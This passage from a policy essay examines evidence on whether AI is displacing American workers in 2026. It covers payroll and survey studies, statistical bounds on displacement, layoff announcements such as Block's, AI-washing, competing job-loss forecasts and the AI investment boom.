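Payroll records also don't show changes to the tasks within a job, which Wang and colleagues found in job advertisements. This omission matters more for junior workers, because employers adjusted senior roles mainly by changing which jobs they advertised, but adjusted junior roles by changing the tasks within those jobs as well.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people to some extent, because it is otherwise hard to explain why the decline is sharpest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the steepest fall in states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways. The size of the effect is uncertain, since adjusting for education halves the gap, Denmark had a decline that was not linked to AI adoption, and past recessions produced similar declines without AI.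 The next few years should make the effect clearer. A gap caused by a general hiring slowdown should narrow when hiring recovers, while one caused by AI may keep growing as the models improve.

### Why layoff laws miss people who were never hired

A firm can shrink its junior staff substantially without dismissing anyone. If it starts with 100 juniors, loses 30% of them each year to departures and promotions, and fills only four of every five vacancies, it will have 94 juniors after one year and 83 after three.

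A law that requires notice or severance pay for layoffs wouldn't help here, because it covers only workers who are laid off. Nobody can identify the 17 people who would have had the missing jobs. They may be graduates who applied elsewhere, took worse work or stayed at college. Those who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance either, because states require recent earnings.

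Making dismissals harder could shift more of the burden onto young people, since a firm that can't easily cut staff can still stop hiring. Meng and Chen find that the relative decline of young workers was about 20% in parts of the economy with above-average union membership and 15% elsewhere. This is consistent with unions protecting existing members at the expense of newcomers. But they ran this comparison after seeing their main results, and it can't show that unions caused the difference. They also found almost no difference between states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions.

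A law about employers' use of AI might also fail to cover a firm that stops hiring trainees because it expects better software next year. The firm has no AI system for a regulator to inspect and no automated decision for an applicant to challenge.

Layoff laws may still matter, because the evidence that lower hiring explains the whole decline is weaker than it first seems. When Meng and Chen leave out people who start and leave a job within the same quarter, lower hiring accounts for about 62% of the relative decline that comes from hiring and departures. Including those people reduces hiring's share to about 19%, and departures account for the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research on California unemployment claims that found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

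Employment can fall by the same amount whether employers freeze hiring, don't replace people who leave, or don't renew short contracts. The right remedy depends on which of these they are doing. To tell them apart, researchers would need records of vacancies, replacements and the reasons people left, linked to each employer's earlier use of AI. The public data that Meng and Chen used contain none of these records.

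## National statistics and what a finding of no effect rules out

If AI had already destroyed a large part of American office work, national statistics would show it, whether employers had dismissed people or stopped hiring. They show no such loss, and most studies that compare workers exposed to AI with others nationwide find no clear effect. These results rule out the most dramatic claims about the present, but not the loss of two or three million jobs, because people still do only a small part of their work with AI and the employment estimates are imprecise.

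### The current totals

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The government also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* had put average growth at nearly 74,000 jobs a month, which the revision reduces to about 67,000.

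Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because people left the labour force (those working or looking for work), which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that firms can't add many workers when almost everyone who wants a job has one. Others were alarmed. The totals don't show which view is right, because payrolls stall both when employers want fewer workers and when fewer workers are available.

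A low unemployment rate is weak evidence against displacement. A bookkeeper who loses her job at 61 and stops looking for another does not count as unemployed. Employment totals also combine the jobs that AI removes with the jobs that it creates. For example, investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, which could hide an equal loss of office jobs. To isolate displacement, researchers have to compare groups of workers.

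### Comparisons of exposed and less exposed workers

Most of these comparisons use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses it to track changes in the mix of occupations. Its researchers explained the method in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings in October 2025. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations most exposed to it should fall. That share hardly moved in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and the unemployed did not increasingly come from exposed occupations. The occupational mix changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

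A year later, the lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss a small effect on jobs but say it would detect a large one. Like payroll records, it would also miss changes in the tasks within an occupation.

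In a study published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for unemployment among the people most at risk. They adapted Eloundou's exposure scores to reflect what people actually do with AI. A task counts only if people already use Claude for it at work, and it counts half if they do it with Claude's help instead of handing it over. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75%.

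The two economists compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no recorded exposure, such as cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. The gap in unemployment between the two groups barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data to January 2026 and found that the exposed group's unemployment had risen by 0.2 percentage points relative to the other group, with a range from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.58.

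Cooks are an odd comparison for programmers because the exposed group earned 47% more on average and its unemployment rose much less in the pandemic. If cooks lost jobs to weak restaurant spending while programmers lost jobs to AI, the gap between their unemployment rates could stay the same. However, *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reaches a similar result with a different exposure score and different groups. It finds that since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

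Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. It would therefore detect a doubling from 3% to 6%. But the exposed group is a quarter of the American labour force, or about 43 million people, so more than 400,000 of them could become unemployed without the method reliably detecting it.

They also found possible harm to beginners. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. There was no such fall among older workers. This is consistent with the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records. Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations stayed flat, but that figure leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the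 survey classifies unemployed people by their last one.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, avoided this problem in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) by selecting people by age and education instead of occupation. They used the same household survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds who had left education and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. They concentrated on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the labour market and this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first summer in which employers used AI widely enough to affect graduates.

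Unemployment among young graduates followed its usual pattern in summer 2026, rising in June and then starting to decline. It did not rise significantly relative to the previous four summers, to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

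The study is good evidence against the sudden collapse that some prominent people had predicted for the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about a slow decline. SIEPR cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. If AI contributed to that rise, its effect is already in some of the summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison. Graduates who settle for a café job also count as employed. A national household survey includes few recent graduates, so moderate changes are hard to distinguish from chance.

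### How much displacement the null results allow

In a November 2026 paper on null results, Meng and Chen ask how employment would have changed if employers had cut jobs to match all the hours AI saved, and whether the published comparisons would have detected the change.

Their central quantity is the response per unit of AI time, which they call *q*. It links the share of an occupation's work time that people spend using AI to the change in employment:

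Change in log employment = −*q* × share of work time done with AI

For small changes, this is close to a percentage. If people in an occupation do 10% of their work with AI and *q* is 0.2, employment there falls by about 2%.

The benchmark comes from Bick's surveys of workers. For the period that matches the Yale comparison, each hour spent using AI saved 0.36 hours. *q* would be 0.36 if employers converted all of that saved time into job cuts or unfilled vacancies, and zero if workers used it to do more or better work.

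Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Yale comparison with the household survey. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to the comparison group, who were mostly workers in occupations with no recorded AI use. The 95% confidence interval ran from a relative fall of 5.0% to a relative rise of 7.6%. Under the paper's assumptions, a fall of 5.0% corresponds to a *q* of 0.39, the largest response consistent with the data.

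Those two numbers imply that the exposed group did about 13 percentage points more of its work with AI than the comparison group. That gap allows a rough estimate of what different amounts of displacement would have looked like.

| Jobs lost, relative to time saved | *q* | Change in exposed group's relative employment | Within the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Half the time saved | 0.18 | −2.3% | Yes |
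| All the time saved | 0.36 | −4.6% | Yes, narrowly |
| Twice the time saved | 0.72 | −9.2% | No |

Because 0.36 is below the limit of 0.39, the data can't rule out that all the saved time became lost jobs. They do rule out much larger losses, such as those that would have occurred if employers, expecting better software soon, had cut two hours of work for every hour that AI saved. The best single estimate is still that exposed occupations grew slightly faster than others, so this comparison doesn't suggest that a loss of 4.6% happened, although the data are compatible with one.

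Converting the benchmark into a number of jobs requires an estimate of total employment. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives 6.9 million unemployed people in November and an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which implies that about 165 million people were employed. Workers reported saving between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours, so full conversion would equal 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs. With a rounder base of 160 million, it would equal 2.2 to 3.5 million. Both ranges are slightly too high because the surveys of AI use cover only people aged 18 to 64.

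The 3.6 million figure measures how much work employers would no longer need for the same output, and many of the people who would have done that work could be working elsewhere. If 3.6 million more people were looking for jobs, unemployment would be about 6%. Unemployment is a poor way to detect slow displacement because about 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either by finding a job or by giving up the search. In Meng and Chen's model, less than 3% of the jobs lost over three years would be visible as unemployment in an average month.

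### How far to trust the calculation

The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small. The limit is 0.38 in a version of the analysis that removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, and 0.37 in another version. An earlier run of the 2015–2019 version, with 499 random resamples of the data, appeared to exclude full conversion, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen increased the number of resamples to almost two million. After seeing the results, they also made several choices about which occupations to include.

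Two other comparisons are consistent with larger job losses. One, based on work by Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, compares the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter up to early 2025. It gives a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. The other uses a government survey of employers covering 686 occupations and gives a limit between 0.54 and 0.63. Its margin of error would have to shrink by at least half to exclude full conversion.

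The employer survey also shows how simpler comparisons can mislead. When Meng and Chen did not separate broad groups of occupations, employment had clearly grown more slowly in occupations where people use AI more. But those occupations had probably also been growing more slowly between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation.
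- The time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score.
- Without AI, employment in the two groups would have followed similar paths.
- Displaced workers don't move into the comparison group, which would exaggerate the decline.
- The people who reported their AI use resemble those in the employment data.

The assumption about AI time matters most. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, reported AI hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as the calculation assumes, though that estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, the exposed group would have done only about three percentage points more of its work with AI, and full conversion would have reduced its relative employment by about 1%. The comparison would have almost no chance of detecting an effect that small, so the null result would be even less informative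 than it appears from the headline numbers.

The benchmark may also be too low, because the surveys can miss AI that runs without an employee and jobs that employers cut in advance. Displacement could therefore exceed what the saved time suggests.

A finding of no effect can rule out more when the records are better. Meng and Chen calculate from Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study that at most about 35% of the time saved by chatbots could have turned into job losses, assuming only young workers lost jobs. The limit also assumes, among other things, that workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots saved as much time as other users. The missing intercept remains a problem too.

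Wider use of AI should make American data more informative even if the surveys don't improve. If AI's share of work time doubled, each hour with it saved as much as now, and employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the exposed group's relative employment would fall by about 9%, well outside the present interval. A null result then would be strong evidence that employers were using most of the saved time for something other than cutting jobs. In late 2026, progressives can't cite the null results as proof that displacement isn't happening, or the 3.6 million as a count of displaced workers.

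### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 report claims to have found a loss of jobs about as large as the null results allow. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers projected white-collar employment to the present from its growth between 2005 and 2019. That trend would give 33.4 million such jobs now, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. The researchers believe the gap comes from jobs that employers never filled rather than from layoffs.

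The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected number, built up over nearly seven years. If white-collar employment would in any case have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it did between 2005 and 2019, there would be no shortfall. There are good reasons to expect slower growth. The labour force grew in the earlier period, but it has shrunk by 1 million, or about 0.6%, in the past year.

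The period from 2005 to 2019 is a reasonable choice because the economy was growing in both years. A trend line that started at the bottom of the 2008–09 recession would have been much steeper. But employment can fall below an extended trend for many reasons. Extending the 1990s trend in total employment would have shown millions of missing jobs by 2003, long before employers could replace workers with language models.

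White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and this part of the estimate doesn't depend on a trend. The other 800,000 missing jobs consist of growth that the trend assumes and any gap that already existed in April 2023. The actual fall is harder to dismiss, and a general shortage of workers doesn't explain it well, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

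It isn't clear that AI caused the fall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, and if white-collar employment was unusually high in April 2023, some of the decline is a return to normal. The Economic Policy Institute points out that hiring is low across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and blames a labour market where employers hire less and workers stay in their jobs. That explains why graduates struggle to find jobs, but not, by itself, why one kind of work shrinks while others grow.

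Job advertisements provide a better comparison. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, it was almost unchanged. The average includes the hiring boom, which may have been stronger in those industries, but a difference between industries is more relevant to AI than a national shortfall. The 1.5 million is best treated as a measure of how weak white-collar employment has been, and AI's share of it is unknown.

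### Labour's share of income

Automation can reduce labour's share of income even when employment holds up, and that share has fallen. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

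Pay can keep up with prices even as the share falls, but recently it hasn't. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, while inflation was 3.7%.

Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened too early for generative AI to have caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which is also at a record low. In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Earlier kinds of automation, foreign competition and weaker unions may have contributed to the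 decline.

The hours that workers report saving give a rough idea of how much AI could have reduced employees' share of income. If employers had turned the whole 2.2% into job cuts, while output and wages stayed the same and the savings went to profit, the national pay bill would be 2.2% smaller and employees' share of income would be 49.6% instead of 50.7%. So on the most extreme reading of the survey data, AI could explain why the share is now below half, but at most a small part of its fall since 2001.

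Even that effect of about one percentage point is unproven, because no national study has shown that employers used the saved time to cut jobs. The AI boom could also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. When technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, their suppliers' profits rise, and total income rises faster than pay. If this spending is the main cause of a fall in labour's share, a crash would push the share back up while making many workers worse off. Workers who fear replacement may also accept smaller pay rises, so AI could slow their pay growth before it is able to do their jobs.

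Comparing industries could help separate these explanations. If AI is replacing labour, pay should be falling relative to output mainly in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and professional services. If the investment boom is responsible, the fall should be mainly among the companies that supply it.

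## Layoff announcements and forecasts of job loss

National statistics don't clearly show how many jobs have been lost to AI, so people who want a number often cite forecasts or the reasons companies give for layoffs. Most of these come from people with a stake in the answer. An executive explaining a layoff is also addressing shareholders, a senator wants support for a bill, and the head of an AI company is describing his own product. Their statements can still be informative, depending on how the speakers reached their conclusions and what they gain if people believe them.

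### The monthly count of announced cuts

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put announced job cuts in November 2026 at 75,321, the most for any November since 2022. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026). From January to November, they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

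Total announced cuts, by contrast, fell to 692,510 in those eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier. More than half of that fall came from government, which announced 92% fewer cuts than in 2025, when the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce. Employers outside government announced roughly 23% fewer cuts overall but attributed more cuts to AI.

The AI figure is very erratic from month to month.

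| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The October fall and November rise in job cuts attributed to AI come from a few large announcements, not from changes in AI's ability to do people's work. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that by 2030 it would employ 20–30% fewer people in product supply, and *Human Resources Director* reports that the company gave AI as one reason. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 of that month's cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. This one multi-year plan therefore probably makes up much of the November AI figure.

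Challenger's researchers draw on public statements and government filings, as HR Dive reports, and sort the cuts by the reason the employer gives. CME Group (2026) warns that the count mixes immediate layoffs with ones planned for much later, and dismissals with attrition, where a company doesn't replace people who leave. It also omits jobs that employers eliminate in small batches. CME Group adds that an announced cut may be a vacancy the company has decided not to fill, and that some cuts never happen.

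Classifying job cuts by cause takes judgement, as two examples from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July show. Visa attributed a 7% reduction to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which the hospital called misleading. Challenger put those cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category that included 20,219 cuts in 2025.

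Even perfect sorting would not show what caused a layoff, because nobody can observe what the employer would have done without AI. Employers also use "because of AI" to mean different things. Software may already do the work, managers may expect it to do so soon, or the company may want to spend the salaries on AI. CME Group reported that Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said of April's cuts that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A worker dismissed for that last reason lost the job because of AI investment rather than automation, so a crash that ended the spending would remove the reason for the cut.

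Announcements are also a poor guide to how many people lose their jobs. In the first ten months of 2025, planned layoffs rose by 65% to just over a million, yet actual layoffs stayed mostly low, according to Carrier Management (2025). In recent years, American employers have laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The cuts that employers blamed on AI in November equal a little over 1% of that monthly figure. But Challenger's count usually leaves out companies that quietly hire fewer beginners, which payroll records suggest is the main change for young workers.

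### The dispute over Block

The layoffs at Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, show how hard it is to check an employer's explanation for cutting jobs. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would dismiss more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he told shareholders in a letter quoted by Kurtenbach (2026). He insisted that the business was strong. Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next morning.

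Critics doubted that AI explained the layoffs at Block. *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* (Small, 2026) pointed out that the company had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its shares had fallen by 40% since early 2025. Dan Dolev, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, thought that most of the cuts probably had nothing to do with AI. According to Futurism's *Block Bloat*, Jason Karsh, a former employee, called them "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume". Human Resources Director's *Inside Block's major lay-off* reported that current and former staff also insisted that AI couldn't replace the people who had gone.

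Aaron Zamost, Block's head of communications from 2015 to 2020, made the most specific objection. He pointed out that the company had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles, which looked to him like "standard prioritization and cost management" (quoted by Gizmodo). This is better evidence than the general charge of bloat because it concerns which jobs were cut, and cuts made because of AI should fall mainly on work that AI does well.

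Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, denied that the cuts were about bloat. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of providing its services) had reached $1 million per employee in 2025 and would be about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of that increase would come from having fewer employees. Going from 10,000 employees to 6,000 raises the figure by two-thirds even if nobody works any differently, and a 20% rise in gross profit accounts for the rest. The figure would rise just as much if the 4,000 people had had little to do, so it isn't evidence against bloat.

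A commentator in UVA Darden's *Is AI the Strategy—or the Scapegoat—Behind Block’s 40% Layoff?* (2026) accepted Dorsey's explanation. In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block develop and release products faster despite the smaller staff, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). In the third quarter, gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier. Block could therefore manage without the people it laid off, at least for a few months, but that could be because AI had taken over their work or because the company had never needed so many staff.

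Block cut more jobs on November 4, although Dorsey had justified the size of the February layoff by saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, says the new cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block had credited AI for an earlier layoff that included policy staff. This time the internal notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI, even though AI is a much more plausible replacement for customer operations staff.

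The company also had a strong financial reason to cut jobs, regardless of what AI could do. It expects the February layoff to save $800–900 million a year, or more than $200,000 for each job cut, and had recorded $495 million in costs for it by September. The savings would cover those costs in about seven months. On the public evidence, overhiring explains a good part of the February cuts and AI probably explains some, but nobody outside Block can say how much. Records of what each team did before and after the layoff, and of who does that work now, would be much better evidence than shareholder letters.

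### Reasons to blame AI and reasons to hide it

Dorsey's critics accused him of AI-washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. An executive who blames AI doesn't have to admit to hiring too many people or to weak sales, and investors may reward a company that seems ahead of its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that some companies do this, according to *Block Cuts 4,000 Jobs and Credits AI*. Altman also has an interest, since OpenAI sells the technology being blamed. The same article cites the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs blamed on AI corrected for overhiring during the pandemic.

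If companies are relabelling ordinary layoffs as AI-related, cuts blamed on AI should rise while cuts blamed on other things fall. In Challenger's data, employers blamed market and economic conditions for 154,126 cuts in the first six months of 2025, but for only 90,075 in the first seven months of 2026. This drop suggests relabelling, but a better year for business could also explain it.

When a company cuts jobs because of AI and later rehires people, it usually suggests that AI was the real reason for the cuts, though critics often treat it as proof that AI was an excuse. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, describes how Klarna, a Swedish lender, began recruiting human customer service staff again after its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. If Klarna had wanted to lose those workers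 anyway, it would have had no reason to replace them. The company seems to have believed in the software and been wrong, as in Doctorow's story about the salesman and the boss. It is hard to know how often this happens.

Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Blaming it for layoffs can bring bad press, frighten the remaining staff and put off recruits. At Montefiore, calling the software AI would have contractually required the hospital to meet union leaders. In the first half of 2025, employers blamed AI for only 75 job cuts but other technology for about 20,000, and Andy Challenger suspected that some of those were really due to AI. He now says companies have gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively. The growth in cuts attributed to AI since 2025 may therefore partly reflect greater candour and partly greater exaggeration. Challenger also expects employers to become more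 careful again about citing AI as regulation takes shape.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing notice of large layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. Press reports in early 2026 found that no employer had yet answered yes, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that had filed notices. Amazon's answer matched what its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors about its 2025 layoffs. He said they were "not even really AI-driven", at least not yet, according to The Star's *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026).

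An empty column could mean that AI had caused almost no layoffs in New York, or that employers saw no benefit in telling the state about AI's role. A regulator could learn more by comparing each company's form with what the company told its shareholders about the same layoff. A company that attributes the layoff to AI in one and denies it in the other is misleading either the state or its shareholders. The form's first year also shows that when disclosure rules rely on the employer's own view of the cause, employers can give whatever answer suits them.

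### Exposure scores and the estimate of 97 million

Forecasts of job loss differ by a factor of about a hundred. At the low end, Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by half a percentage point as more companies adopt it, according to The Star. The table compares that with the better-known forecasts, using the November figures of about 165 million people employed and 6.9 million unemployed.

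| Forecast | Basis | What it would mean now |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's committee staff, October 2025: up to 97 million jobs in ten years | ChatGPT's assessment of job descriptions | 59% of all jobs |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | Personal judgement | 10 to 27 million more unemployed |
| Acemoglu, July 2026: AI could do 10% of jobs within ten years | Personal judgement, informed by his research | 16 to 17 million jobs |
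| Goldman Sachs, reported in March 2026: half a point more unemployment | Bank economists' projection | Under 1 million more unemployed |

Sanders's Democratic staff on the Senate committee on health, education and labour gave ChatGPT descriptions of occupations and asked what share of each AI and automation could replace within ten years. ChatGPT gave figures of 89% for fast-food and counter workers, 64% for accountants and 47% for truck drivers. The staff then multiplied each percentage by the number of people in the occupation and added up the results.

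The main fault is that Sanders's staff asked ChatGPT for a prediction about companies, prices and robots over a decade. ChatGPT can only produce a plausible answer from what people have written, including earlier predictions of mass automation, and a different wording of the question could give a different total. Eloundou and co-authors also used GPT-4 for their exposure scores, but they asked it only whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and they compared its answers with those of human raters.

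The more basic problem is that the 97 million is close to an exposure count, and job loss also depends on how much time AI saves, how widely employers use it and how demand responds to lower prices. Suppose 60% of the work done by one million clerks is exposed. Reading that as a forecast gives 600,000 lost jobs. But if AI only halves the time those tasks take, it could save 30% of the clerks' hours. If, over ten years, employers find it worth using for a quarter of the exposed work, the saving is 7.5%. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, Bessen's formula then gives a loss of about 38,000 jobs.

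Suppose instead that AI does all of the exposed work by itself and every employer adopts it. With the same elasticity, the formula gives a loss of about 370,000 jobs. If lower prices raise demand enough, employment could grow in either case. The exposure score is useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but it is 60% throughout, so it can't be used to tell these outcomes apart.

Acemoglu used similar steps in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, to be exposed to AI, and estimated that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Both inputs are disputable, and the second is probably too low for the AI of late 2026, but a critic can identify which one is wrong and recalculate.

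In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were describing what machines might become able to do, but newspapers widely reported the figure as a forecast of job losses. Thirteen years later, more Americans are in work than in 2013.

Given this history, progressives should not use the 97 million figure as evidence. The remedies in Sanders's report don't depend on it, and a senator who quotes it invites opponents to discuss ChatGPT instead of the remedies. The history doesn't show that AI will be harmless, though, since today's systems can do far more than those of 2013.

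### Forecasts that rest on judgement

Amodei has not published a calculation to support his warning about entry-level office jobs. He knows more than most people about what the next models will do, but not necessarily about how quickly insurers and law firms will reorganise. His warning advertises the power of his product, but it also invites regulation and public anger, which could hurt his business.

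The two parts of the prediction are also hard to reconcile. Raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work. The Burning Glass Institute counts 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and nearly two-thirds of them would have to be entry-level for half of the entry-level jobs to total 10 million. A broader definition of white-collar work would lower that share. Without one, 10% unemployment would also require heavy losses among experienced workers, which the payroll records don't yet show.

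Amodei deserves credit for giving numbers and a date. But he said that AI *could* do this and gave no probability, so even steady unemployment until May 2030, the end of his forecast period, would not strictly prove him wrong.

Acemoglu's figure of 10% is credible partly because he is a well-known sceptic with no obvious reason to inflate it. It is about double the 4.6% in his 2024 paper, though the 10% refers to jobs and the 4.6% to tasks. It also isn't quite a forecast of job losses, because employers won't necessarily have AI do everything it could.

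For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

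Combining many forecasts reduces the influence of any one person's interests or enthusiasm. However, forecasters who do well on questions that resolve within a year or two may not do well on a question about 2047, and the panel answered in April and May, before the rapid advances of the autumn. More importantly, the milestone requires far more capable AI than job loss does. An employer can replace many of its claims clerks with AI that can't do a barrister's work well. Someone could therefore accept the panel's dates and still expect Acemoglu's 10%, or even much of what Amodei predicts.

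Acemoglu's figure is the most useful of these for policy because it describes a significant loss that policymakers could plan for. If employers replaced 10% of today's jobs over ten years, that would be about 1.65 million jobs a year, compared with the roughly 20 million people they already lay off or discharge annually. The total would be manageable if the losses were spread evenly, but losses concentrated in particular occupations would make it harder for people to find similar work. A waiter who loses a job can usually look for another as a waiter, whereas a claims clerk may find that other insurers are cutting the same job.

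## Financial data on the investment boom

The companies behind the AI boom publish much of what they spend, earn and borrow, whereas researchers have to infer how many jobs have been lost to AI. The companies' accounts help to show how large future profits would have to be, how soon the companies need them and who would lose money if those profits didn't come, but they can't establish whether there is a bubble.

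Signs of a bubble would include share prices that make sense only if profits multiply, revenue too small to pay for equipment before it is obsolete, borrowers who need new money to keep going, and idle data centres. Idle data centres would be the clearest sign, because they would mean companies had built more than customers wanted. In late 2026 the financing looks stretched, but computing capacity is still scarce.

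### Share prices and the autumn falls

An investor who pays $25 for a share that earns $1 a year gets a 4% return if profits never grow. A ten-year US government bond paid 5.02% on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so the share is worth buying only for someone who expects growth. If the company's profit doubles in five years, the price may turn out to have been reasonable, so high prices show only that investors expect strong growth.

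The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) found that US share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. In November 2026, after sharp falls, the Bank still considered prices high on some measures and dependent on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI.

The gains are also concentrated. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Those figures imply that their share of the market grew from roughly a seventh to a quarter, so retirement savings in a fund that tracks the whole market now depend much more on AI than they did in 2022.

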